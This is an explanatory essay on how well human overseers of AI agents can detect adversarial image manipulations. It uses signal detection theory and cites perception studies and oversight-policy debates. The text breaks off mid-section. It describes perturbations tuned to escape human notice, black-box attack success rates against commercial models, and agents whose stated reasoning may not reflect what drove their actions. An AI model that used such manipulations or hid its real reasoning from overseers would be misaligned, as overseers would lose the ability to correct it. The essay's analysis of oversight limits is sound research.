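# How Far Human Overseers Can Detect Manipulations Too Subtle to Notice

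## How detection of faint signals is measured

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer watches an AI system and steps in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists spotting malicious manipulation among the overseer's tasks, along with catching inaccurate outputs and recognising failures. In one of its worked examples, hospital software estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan, and a senior radiologist audits the results.

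Suppose this software is an agent, an AI system that carries out several steps toward a goal on its own. It reads the scan, writes a report and moves the patient up or down the queue. Somebody has altered one scan on its way to the agent, but the picture still looks like any other head scan. It shows a small bleed, and the agent reports a low probability of one. The radiologist, who has forty more cases to get through, sees nothing strange in the picture and approves the report.

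The radiologist could have caught this by finding the bleed, which takes ordinary medical skill, or by noticing that somebody had tampered with the scan. These are separate abilities, so someone who reads scans very well can still be very bad at spotting tampering.

A manipulation is a deliberate change to an agent's inputs or reasoning, meant to alter what the agent does. An accidentally blurry scan is not a manipulation, even if it misleads the agent just as badly. One kind of manipulation is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, computed to make a model misread it. Researchers often state its size as ε (epsilon), the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 120 can end up between 112 and 128.

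ε limits a physical quantity, and it is a poor guide to visibility. A perturbation that brightens every pixel by 8 steps leaves a slightly lighter picture that few people would question. Another that pushes neighbouring pixels 8 steps in opposite directions leaves a grain, which may show up plainly on a smooth background. Both have the same ε. Getting from a physical size to a statement about what people can see takes an experiment, and psychologists have been arguing about how to run and read that experiment since the nineteenth century.

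### Thresholds

Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Its oldest law, named after the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, states that the smallest difference a person can detect is roughly proportional to the starting level. Someone who needs one extra gram to notice a change in a 50-gram weight would need about two extra grams at 100. In *Signal Detection Theory*, the vision scientist Michael Landy lists brightness, size, weight, speed and loudness among the quantities that follow this law. Under the law, whether a change is too small to notice depends on the starting level as well as the size of the change.

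Experimenters later in the century wanted to know how strong a stimulus must be before anyone notices it. They pictured this threshold as a doorway that stronger stimuli would always get through and weaker ones never would, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Signal detection theory*. But in their measurements, a listener would report a very faint sound and then miss a much louder one. So the experimenters took an average, defined the threshold as the intensity that a person reports half the time, and attributed the variation to imprecise procedure.

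Gustav Fechner, the German scientist who published *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860, had a better explanation of the scatter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with weights of 20 and 18 grams. A person who lifts both many times will occasionally judge the lighter one to be heavier. Fechner proposed that the nervous system adds random noise to every sensation, so the lighter weight sometimes really does feel heavier. The person is accurately reporting a noisy sensation, not guessing. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve that Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out for errors of measurement), the share of mistakes gives the distance between the two average sensations, in units of the noise. *Rediscovering the Past*, a history of the idea, credits Fechner with the first theory of this kind and complains that it vanished despite its results.

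This work produced the psychometric function, a curve that relates a signal's strength to how often an observer reports it or, in a choice task, picks it out. The curve is usually S-shaped. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) fitted one for distorted pictures, using generic distortions from an image-quality database that were not designed to fool a model. Observers saw an original next to a distorted copy and had to pick out the copy. Five observers judged each of 20 distortion levels 15 times, making 1,500 choices in total.

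In such a task, an observer who can't see the difference is right half the time by chance, and one who sees it clearly is always right. The team set the threshold midway between the two, at 75% correct. Observers reached that level at a distortion of 0.44, give or take 0.05, on a scale where 0 is invisible and 1 is the worst-looking distortion in the database.

People can detect some distortions below what Alabau-Bosque and colleagues call an invisibility threshold, although the paper treats anything under it as something people cannot see. On the paper's own curve, an observer who faces a distortion just under 0.44 still picks the right picture almost three times in four. The curve does not change abruptly at that point, and the threshold would have been lower if the team had set it at 65% correct. A threshold is a useful convention for summarising a smooth curve in one number, but it does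 not mark the point where detection stops.

When an observer sees one image at a time and answers yes or no, as an overseer normally does, the resulting psychometric function mixes several influences. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how to separate them: the observer's ability to tell signal from noise sets the steepness of the curve, their willingness to say yes sets its horizontal position, and lapses of attention and guesses set its top and bottom ends. The 50% threshold therefore depends partly on willingness to say yes. If two radiologists have identical eyesight, the one more reluctant to call a scan altered will have a higher threshold.

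### Sensitivity and criterion

Experimenters had long suspected that listeners' reports depended on more than what they could hear. EBSCO mentions some listeners who did not want to miss a sound and others who did not want to look foolish by reporting one that was not there. A standard precaution was the catch trial, in which the experimenter plays no sound. But when listeners know that most trials are catch trials, they say yes less often and so score fewer hits on the same sounds.

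Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, dropped the fixed threshold and treated detection as a decision based on noisy evidence. David Green and John Swets developed this approach at length in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, and psychologists have since applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and baggage screening. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who must detect errors and unfairness in the output of AI systems. Researchers can apply it to manipulations without new theory once they decide what counts as the signal.

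Each time an overseer looks at a medical image, they gather some amount of evidence that somebody has altered it. Clean images produce such evidence too, because scanners add noise, file compression leaves marks and some patients have unusual anatomy. Across many clean images, the amount of evidence forms a bell curve, and across many altered images it forms another with a higher average. If the alteration is faint, the two curves overlap heavily, so a given amount of evidence could have come from a clean image or an altered one.

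Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from altered images and the average from clean ones, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The overseer also sets a cut-off, called the criterion (c), and judges an image altered if the evidence is above it. An altered image above the cut-off is a hit, an altered image below it is a miss, and a clean image above it is a false alarm.

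Nobody can look inside the overseer's head and measure the curves, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to recover both quantities:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The false-alarm rate shows how far the cut-off lies above the average clean image, and the hit rate shows how far it lies below the average altered one. Adding these distances gives d′, the gap between the two averages. The criterion c is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is zero when the observer has no bias, positive when they are reluctant to say "altered" and negative when they are inclined to say it.

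An overseer who flags 60% of the altered scans and 40% of the clean ones has z(60%) = 0.253 and z(40%) = −0.253, so d′ ≈ 0.51 and c = 0. For an overseer who flags 80% of the altered scans and 20% of the clean ones, the z values are 0.842 and −0.842, so d′ ≈ 1.68 and c is again 0. Measured by d′, the second overseer separates altered from clean scans more than three times as well, although the share of altered scans flagged rises only from 60% to 80%.

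Comparing two hit rates is worse than imprecise, because a hit rate alone is compatible with almost any level of skill. Here are four overseers who all catch 80% of altered images:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The overseer in the top row cannot tell altered images from clean ones and flags four in five of both. The resulting 80% detection rate is accurate, but it doesn't show any ability to detect alterations.

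Averaging the two kinds of correct answer does not solve the problem either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a test of memory for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, which makes 84% correct overall. The other recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%, which makes 74% correct. d′ is about 2 for both, so their scores differ only because the second person says "old" more readily.

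An overseer's results can vary widely with their criterion, even when their skill stays the same. With d′ at 1.68, an overseer who accepts false alarms on 20% of clean images has an 80% hit rate. If the hospital complains about wasted time and the overseer cuts false alarms to 1%, the hit rate falls to about 26%. The criterion depends on the overseer's expectations and the consequences of errors, and it becomes stricter when targets are rare.

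An exercise in Hanover College's teaching page *Is There a Threshold?* shows the problem with defining a threshold as the stimulus level that an observer reports detecting 50% of the time. The student sets d′ to zero, so that the stimulus is black on black or silence on silence, and then adjusts the criterion. At one setting the observer says yes half the time, which meets the classical definition of threshold even though there is no stimulus.

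Published values of c are not always comparable, because Landy measures c from the average of the noise, while others measure it from the midpoint between the noise and signal averages. Landy's example observer has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal, which gives d′ = 1.17 and c = 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, the same observer's c is about −0.20, which indicates a slight lean toward yes. A reader who mistook 0.385 for a midpoint value would think the observer was cautious.

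High values of d′ from short tests are also somewhat suspect. An overseer with no false alarms in 25 clean images has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ would be infinite. The usual correction is to count half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 2% and, with an 80% hit rate, a d′ of about 2.9. If the overseer had the same hit rate and no false alarms in 100 clean images, the correction would give a rate of 0.5% and a d′ of about 3.4.

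*The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) reports two experiments on how well the theory describes real people. The observers came close to the best possible behaviour, which is to maximise expected gain. But they knew exactly what to look for, a condition called "signal known exactly". An overseer looking for manipulations rarely knows this, and should perform worse for that reason alone.

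A rival family of models keeps a kind of threshold. In the version Landy describes, every look leaves the observer in one of two states, "detect" or "no detect", but the observer sometimes distrusts that state and answers against it. Researchers can compare the accounts by having one observer work at several criteria and plotting hits against false alarms on a graph called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Two-state models predict two straight lines, while signal detection theory predicts a smooth, bowed curve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that people can say they are 80% or 90% sure, which is difficult to explain with only two states. Psychologists still dispute the shape of these curves. The simple form of signal detection theory also assumes equally wide bell curves for signal and noise, but real data often depart from that assumption.

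The dispute matters to oversight because, if the evidence comes in degrees, an alteration that an overseer missed usually still slightly affected their impression of the image. A confidence rating such as "probably fine, 70%" lets the overseer convey a little of that information, which is lost if they can only approve or reject the image.

### Forced choice

An experimenter can prevent reluctance to report a signal, rather than correct for it afterwards, by using a two-way forced choice. The observer sees a clean image and an altered one and must say which is which, without the option of answering "I saw nothing."

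The link to d′ takes a few steps. Each image yields a noisy amount of evidence, and the sensible rule is to pick the image with more of it. What decides the answer is therefore the difference between the two amounts. On average that difference equals d′. Its noise is larger than the noise in a single image, because two independent sources of noise add up, and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2. The observer is right whenever the difference favours the altered image, which happens with the probability that the bell curve assigns to d′/√2. Turning this around gives

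d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

In forced choice, d′ is 0 at 50% correct, 0.95 at 75% (the conventional threshold) and 1.81 at 90%. Landy also notes that the proportion correct in forced choice equals the area under the same observer's ROC curve, so a single percentage summarises yes/no performance across all possible criteria.

According to the formula, an overseer at the textbook threshold (d′ = 0.95) with no bias toward either answer would catch 68% of altered images and wrongly flag 32% of clean ones. Few workplaces would tolerate that many false alarms. If the overseer may flag only 1% of clean images, the hit rate drops to between 8% and 9%, so a manipulation exactly at the threshold could go undetected more than nine times in ten.

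Forced choice does not entirely remove bias because, as Landy points out, people often favour one position or one of two time slots. It can also overstate an observer's ability. A person who sees the original beside the altered copy can compare them directly, while the radiologist has one scan and no clean version to compare it with. Forced-choice results are good evidence of what the eye can detect under test conditions, but they greatly overestimate what an overseer will report during a normal working day.

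### What "below threshold" can mean

People say that a manipulation is "below threshold" in situations that have little in common, and the confusion is costly because the remedies differ.

Often the signal is weak, with d′ small but above zero. At d′ = 0.2, an observer in a two-way forced choice is right about 56% of the time, which feels like guessing to the observer and looks like it in a small experiment. Telling 56% from 50% with the usual statistical safeguards takes something like 600 trials. A report that "participants performed at chance", based on a handful of participants with 50 trials each, is therefore weak evidence that nobody can see the change. In theory, combining 100 independent looks multiplies d′ by ten (the square root of 100), raising it from 0.2 to 2. Real looks are not independent, since the same image has the same grain every time and colleagues share blind spots,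 so combining them still helps, but by less than this.

A signal may also be missing altogether from what the overseer sees. The screen may show a reduced copy of the scan, and the reduction may have wiped out the alteration. The overseer may get only the agent's written report, or somebody may have tampered with a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working toward an answer) that the interface does not display. The evidence from altered cases then has the same distribution as the evidence from clean ones, so d′ is exactly zero and the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every criterion. An overseer who grows suspicious and flags 30% of all cases will catch 30% of the manipulations, the same share as random flagging would catch.

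Training, rest and bonuses can change only this overseer's criterion. Detection can improve only if the overseer is shown something different. If the altered and clean cases put identical content on the overseer's screen, d′ is zero, so no trials are needed to establish that the signal is absent.

The most contested case is a signal that sways someone's judgement without their noticing it. The usual vocabulary comes from *Priming with and without awareness* (1984), in which Cheesman and Merikle distinguished an objective threshold, the signal strength at which forced choices fall to chance, from a higher subjective threshold, at which people say they are only guessing. Between the two, people claim to see nothing but choose correctly more often than chance. Cheesman and Merikle showed people colour words very briefly, then covered them with a pattern. The words affected how fast people then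 named a colour, even when they believed they were guessing, but the effect disappeared once the words fell below the objective threshold.

An overseer could sincerely call an altered image normal even though the alteration had slightly shifted their judgment of what the image shows.

Researchers dispute whether the gap is real. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* presents the sceptics' argument, which again concerns criteria. They argue that people who are unsure whether they saw something tend to say they did not, so much "unseen" material may be faintly seen but unreported. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* reports a test of this using a measure of confidence that does not depend on people's readiness to say yes. The test found no evidence of unconscious perception. Participants' confidence matched that of an ideal observer, and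 the two thresholds were effectively the same. This seriously challenges Cheesman and Merikle, though briefly shown and masked stimuli differ considerably from a scan that a radiologist can study for a minute.

If the sceptics are right, overseers notice influences that they don't report, and a forced choice or a lower bar for raising doubts should reveal many of them. If the sceptics are wrong, an overseer's sincere report of seeing nothing odd is poor evidence that the image did not affect their judgement. Giving one group the clean version and another the altered version, then comparing their conclusions, would test whether it did.

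## Four views of what limits a human monitor

A radiologist who approves an altered scan may have missed the alteration for several reasons, and the right fix depends on which one it was. Some vision researchers hold that machines respond to image features that people barely register, in which case nobody could have done better. Others believe that people register more than they normally report. Researchers who study how people work with automation tend to blame how the job is set up, with hurried approvals and badly chosen information. Critics of oversight policy think the hospital was wrong to rely on the radiologist to catch the alteration.

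Few of these people were writing about tampering, so applying their arguments to an overseer requires an extra inference, which is sometimes weak. The vision researchers wanted to know whether neural networks are good models of human sight, and the best-known policy critic was writing about government algorithms.

### Machines use features that people do not

The idea goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. One explanation is that a network in training can use anything in the pixels that predicts the label, including "non-robust" features, which go along with a category but which a slight change to the image can destroy. People rely mostly on sturdier features such as shape. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do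 adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, mention an extreme case in which researchers added one telltale pixel per category to training pictures, and the networks learned to go by that pixel and ignore the rest of the image.

On this view, a network's answer can depend on features that people don't use to recognise things. Someone who changes only those features changes the network's answer, while a person still sees the same object. Effort, training and bonuses cannot help, because they don't change the person's visual system. In signal detection theory, this means d′ is close to zero.

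The step about effort is the weakest, for a reason that Dujmović and colleagues give. They conclude that networks often use features "that humans can see but ignore", and they reject the idea that human eyes are simply too coarse. The same procedure produced some images that people could match to the machine's label and others that they could not, and it would be odd if networks relied on invisible detail only in the images people failed to match. Many attacks also make obvious changes, such as altering an object's colours or pose.

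An overseer could in principle start paying attention to a visible alteration they had been ignoring. But looking harder would not reveal its significance, because a person cannot tell from an object's odd colour that a network now classifies it as something else. The argument is therefore more convincing about whether people can recognise what an alteration means to a machine than about whether they can notice it.

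### People can see more than they report

Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that researchers often asserted that people could not make sense of adversarial images, but few had tested this. One team altered handwritten digits, found that people still read them as before, and concluded that people could not perceive the changes. That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone can see that a 4 looks slightly like a 7 and still sensibly call it a 4.

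People distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. An image classifier can't express this distinction because it must pick a label from a fixed list. So when an experimenter asks "What is this?", a person may not mention the resemblance that led to the classifier's label. Zhou and Firestone instead asked people to guess the classifier's label, and their guesses matched it more often than chance. If people can detect more than their answers to the usual question show, an overseer's silence about an altered image is poor evidence that they could not have detected anything.

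The paper also makes a general prediction, the "knowable noise" conjecture. It holds that people will judge an adversarial image to resemble whatever the machine mistook it for, provided three conditions are met. The attack must leave marks that a physical sensor such as the eye can pick up, it must be robust and transfer to other systems, and the system it fools must recognise things about as accurately as people do.

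These conditions exclude many manipulations. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher perturbations that spread tiny changes over every pixel, and they note that some are too small to alter any pixel value on a screen. For those, d′ is exactly zero whatever question the viewer is asked.

Their participants also knew that a machine had given a surprising answer, and in most of the experiments they chose from a list of possible labels. The authors reply that real situations can narrow the options too. For example, a person who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign can guess that the machine read a different number. That is fair, but it assumes the person already suspects that sign, whereas a radiologist with forty scans to approve does not know which one to ask about.

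Gamaleldin Elsayed, Michael Mozer and other researchers make the more cautious claim that altered images influence people, which is much less than making them misread what they see. An earlier study by Elsayed and others found that altered pictures, flashed for less than a tenth of a second, slightly shifted people's choices toward the machine's error. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) again claim an influence in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They accept that an observer might well dismiss the perturbation as a harmless imaging artifact, in which case an overseer would see the alteration but have no reason to report it.

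### The job gets in the way

Langer and colleagues start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk reliably. Overseers can do that only if they reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Detection depends on sensitivity and on willingness to report, and features of the task, the system and the person may affect either. Since employers choose the tasks, systems and people, they have some control over how many errors their overseers catch.

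The paper adds that nobody can measure the detection of unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. The same problem arises with tampering. If a hospital asks for reports of "anything suspicious" without deciding whether a cropped edge or heavy compression counts, nobody can say whether a report was a hit or a false alarm.

An AI tool's design can also change the user's criterion, meaning how much evidence they demand, without changing the usual scores. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) illustrates this with two forensic analysts who use different AI tools to search thousands of files, and calls for evaluations that check each tool's effect on its user's criterion. To use invented numbers, suppose half the files are relevant. One analyst flags 90% of the relevant files and 30% of the others, while the second flags 70% and 10%. Both are right 80% of the time and have a d′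 of about 1.81, but the second analyst misses three times as many relevant files.

In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the right information reach the overseer, who must then notice it and interpret it correctly. An interface that shows the radiologist only the agent's written report does not provide the information. A cluttered screen provides it but makes it hard to notice. A radiologist who notices a strange grain in the scan but blames an old scanner has misinterpreted the evidence.

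A correct suspicion helps only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that works in time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) likewise say that overseers need power over the system, knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Employers can undermine these conditions by setting productivity targets that reward quick approval. Gaube's group applied the framework to hiring and found a risk that two officially designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

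The framework also divides oversight among several groups of people. Some people check individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. This can help catch faint manipulations, because evidence too weak to notice in one scan may become clear across hundreds.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic about present practice and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and neither testing before release nor reviewing the final output will reliably catch their errors, so somebody has to supervise them while they work. Supervision takes attention, critical judgement and skill at the underlying task. Long use of automation weakens all three, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge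 argued in 1983 when she described the "ironies of automation". Agents also produce large amounts of material to read and repeatedly request permission, which people learn to give without much thought.

They also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent, so training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful. This mechanism is plausible, but much of their evidence on agents consists of early findings and users' own reports.

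One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They think developers and employers could still prevent a good part of the damage through measures such as slowing overseers down at important decisions, rotating them between tasks and planting known errors.

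### Human detection should not be the main safeguard

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight they require. Green also argued that the policies cause harm, because having a person in the loop makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and gives its vendor and the agency using it someone else to blame. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the system.

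In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, checked by doctors who are right in 80%. The doctors' difficulty is knowing when to overrule the tool. If the only possible diagnoses are "normal" and "abnormal", overruling it corrects a wrong output but turns a right one into an error. Right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so the doctors improve on the tool only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one.

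Signal detection theory shows how competent people can make a good system worse. Doctors with a d′ of 1.68 and no bias would overrule 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to 80%. With the same skill and a stricter criterion, they might overrule 51% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, raising accuracy to 90.6%. The best possible criterion would raise it to only about 92%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and doctors who merely ask for a second look do less damage.

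Meanwhile, according to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that people are more willing to adopt AI when a human is involved, and much less evidence that the human reduces the risk. The article calls the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act "at best, empirically naïve". (The EU has postponed the Act's duties for a large group of high-risk systems to December 2027, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports.)

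Green's premise that people cannot do the job may be too sweeping. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) also warns of a false sense of security, but notes that no general assessment of overseers' reliability exists. People sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes reject better advice because it came from an algorithm. This objection does not defeat Green's proposal, which only requires an agency to show that its own overseers can do what the agency claims.

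### Where the views conflict

The four views are largely compatible. Zhou and Firestone agree with Dujmović and colleagues that people cannot make sense of some adversarial images. They disagree about the cause, which Zhou and Firestone consider to be largely the limits of eyes and screens, and about how far people classify images as the machine does when the alteration is plainly visible. Better working conditions could also bring out hidden sensitivity where it exists. Better schedules or bonuses will not help with a signal that never reaches the screen, but Gaube and colleagues already treat missing information as a separate failure.

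Those who want to improve the monitor's job also accept that human oversight may not always work. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's warning about an illusion of control and concede that supervising multi-agent systems in real time may be infeasible. The EU's data protection supervisor counts oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes (EDPS, 2025), a standard Green could accept. The remaining disagreement is whether to deploy a system while the evidence is thin and work on its oversight, or to hold it back until someone shows that the oversight works.

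That depends partly on what people can see. If people who are forced to choose between clean and altered images still do no better than chance, Green's case becomes much stronger for that class of manipulation. If they choose well but seldom raise an alarm in normal work, the cause could be fatigue, the rarity of real cases, reluctance to report or a failure to grasp what the alteration means. An employer can do more about some of these than others.

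Reasoning text may need a separate account of what limits the monitor. An overseer can read every word of a reasoning trace, so visual limits hardly matter, but a false step can look exactly like a true one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, in which case even a perfect reader could miss the problem.

The most practical of these disputes is over how much detection ability better design can recover, and one recent result gives reason to doubt the optimistic view. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI system that grew steadily less reliable. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the system's. These participants kept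 the ability they needed, since their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their final answers got worse as the system did.

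## Whether people notice that an image has been altered

The simplest task for an overseer is to judge whether an image has been altered at all, without having to say what changed or how a machine would misread the result. (An alteration may also sway people who never notice it, but that is a separate matter.) Success at even this task depends on much more than the size of the change.

### What makes a change visible

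An alteration is easier to see if it has high contrast, meaning its brightness differs a lot from that of its surroundings. The contrast people need depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. In good light, people are most sensitive at a few cycles per degree, where a contrast of 1% or less can be enough. They need much more contrast for finer patterns, and at around 50 or 60 cycles per degree they see only an even grey.

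Many adversarial perturbations look like fine grain. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels to the inch, seen from 60 centimetres, one degree of the visual field covers about 40 pixels, so the finest possible grain has about 20 cycles per degree. From twice as far away, it has about 40, which is close to the limit of sight. An overseer can stop seeing a faint grain just by sitting back, and may see it again by zooming in.

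A rough calculation shows how ε affects what people can see. On a typical screen, shifting neighbouring pixels in a mid-grey patch one step up and one step down gives a contrast of about 1.7%, and shifting them eight steps gives about 14%. At 20 cycles per degree people need a contrast of roughly 5% to 10%, so they should miss the one-step grain and see the eight-step grain. *DASH* (2025) describes existing attack methods that favour the kinds of detail people see least well.

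Screens also limit what viewers can see. Most show brightness only in whole steps, so *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) left changes smaller than ε = 1 out of its viewing test. Radiologists often stretch a narrow band of grey levels across the display's full brightness range to bring out soft tissue. This magnifies any alteration within the band, but also the scanner's noise.

Texture hides alterations, an effect called masking. Faint grain is easier to see on a clear sky than on grass or fur, which already contain thousands of small variations. Masking is strongest when the texture and the alteration are about equally fine and run in the same direction.

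Having the original to compare also helps people notice alterations, as it does in forced choice. Without it, they can notice an alteration only if it looks wrong. If somebody recolours a cream wall pale green, the change is obvious beside the original, but a pale green wall looks ordinary on its own.

### Why ε predicts visibility poorly

ε ignores how many pixels change, where they are and what surrounds them. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how much this matters. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step until they found it just noticeable. They could step back to the original at any time. The analysis kept only the 42 people, out of 68, who passed every attention check.

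In most versions every altered colour value moved by the same number of steps, so the point at which a participant stopped was also the ε at which they noticed the change. These are the median results for the cat:

| What changed | Median ε when people noticed |
|---|---|
| A central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| A central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
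| 288 red values scattered at random | 62 |

When the alteration affected only the red value of a single pixel, many participants gave up without seeing it, even at 128 steps.

Participants decided for themselves what counted as "just noticeable", so the absolute numbers partly reflect how cautious they were. Caution doesn't easily explain the differences between rows, because the same people judged all the versions. Sen and colleagues also tested other ways of adding up pixel changes and three more elaborate measures of image difference, but none matched what people saw.

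ε can also make an invisible change look large. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly is almost undetectable to people, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out, yet it can alter many pixel values considerably.

Some similarity measures learned from data do better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared several types of attack and found a correlation of 0.94 between one learned measure and how noticeable the alterations were to people. But success with one set of distortions may not carry over to another. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested six measures on shifts, rotations, scaling and changes in the colour of the light, and none had humanlike thresholds for all four. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports two similarity scores for its images but does not call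 even the ε = 8 versions imperceptible.

### People and models on the same photographs

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested both people and image classifiers on photographs from a collection covering 200 bird species. They recruited 330 people online. Each person saw 50 images, one at a time, and said whether each had been altered. The images came from 10 photographs, each shown in its clean original form and with alterations at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Before starting, participants saw an example at ε = 8 and another at ε = 1, each next to a clean image, so they knew what to look for and that it could be hard to see.

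People almost always missed the alterations at ε = 1. They flagged more than half of the images at ε = 4 and more than 80% at ε = 8.

Calculating d′ from these hit rates also requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that people flagged. The result at ε = 1 suggests that this rate was low, since a clean photograph should look no more suspicious than one altered by a single step. If it was 20%, a hit rate of 50% at ε = 4 would give a d′ of 0.84, and 80% at ε = 8 would give 1.68. If it was 10%, the values would be 1.28 and 2.12. These false-alarm rates are assumed, but the resulting values suggest that people could see the larger changes.

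The classifiers failed much earlier. The table compares people with two versions of one classifier, DenseNet121. The ordinary version correctly identifies 76.9% of clean photographs. The hardened version, trained on altered images (a defence called adversarial training), correctly identifies 60.7%.

| ε | How often people noticed | Ordinary model correct | Hardened model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
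| 1 | Rarely | 0.05% | 51.4% |
| 2 | Less than half the time | 0.00% | 42.5% |
| 4 | More than half the time | 0.01% | 26.7% |
| 8 | Over 80% of the time | 0.00% | 7.8% |

At ε = 1, the ordinary model gets about one in 2,000 photographs right. People notice the change about half the time at ε = 4, so an attacker can defeat the model with a quarter of that change. An even smaller change might work, but ε = 1 was the smallest tested.

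The gap is sometimes narrower. A slight change can disrupt the small details that tell 200 kinds of bird apart. On a set of small pictures in ten broad categories, an ordinary model still got 39% of them right at ε = 1 and 6% at ε = 2, but almost none at ε = 4.

These tests also included attacks that use full knowledge of the model. Attackers without that knowledge usually have to change the image more, but people may still miss the changes. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports one such attack that succeeded 76% of the time at ε = 10 and 99% at ε = 18. Eleven viewers voted on whether each face had been altered, and over that range the majority was right for only 47% to 64% of faces. One reason may be that the average change was only about 5 steps, well below the permitted maximum. Such attacks also work on current commercial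 models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 60% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*.

Hardening a model can also help the overseer, because attackers then need to make more visible changes. An attacker would need a change of about ε = 8 to fool the hardened bird classifier more than nine times in ten, and most people in the study noticed changes of that size. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also reports that visible artifacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. However, hardening makes the model less accurate on clean photographs.

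### Why faces gave a different result

A test with faces produced much lower detection rates at the same ε. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter people's photographs to prevent anyone from using them to train an image generator to imitate the person. At each ε, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of photographs, with the original and altered versions side by side. They identified the altered one 35% of the time at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

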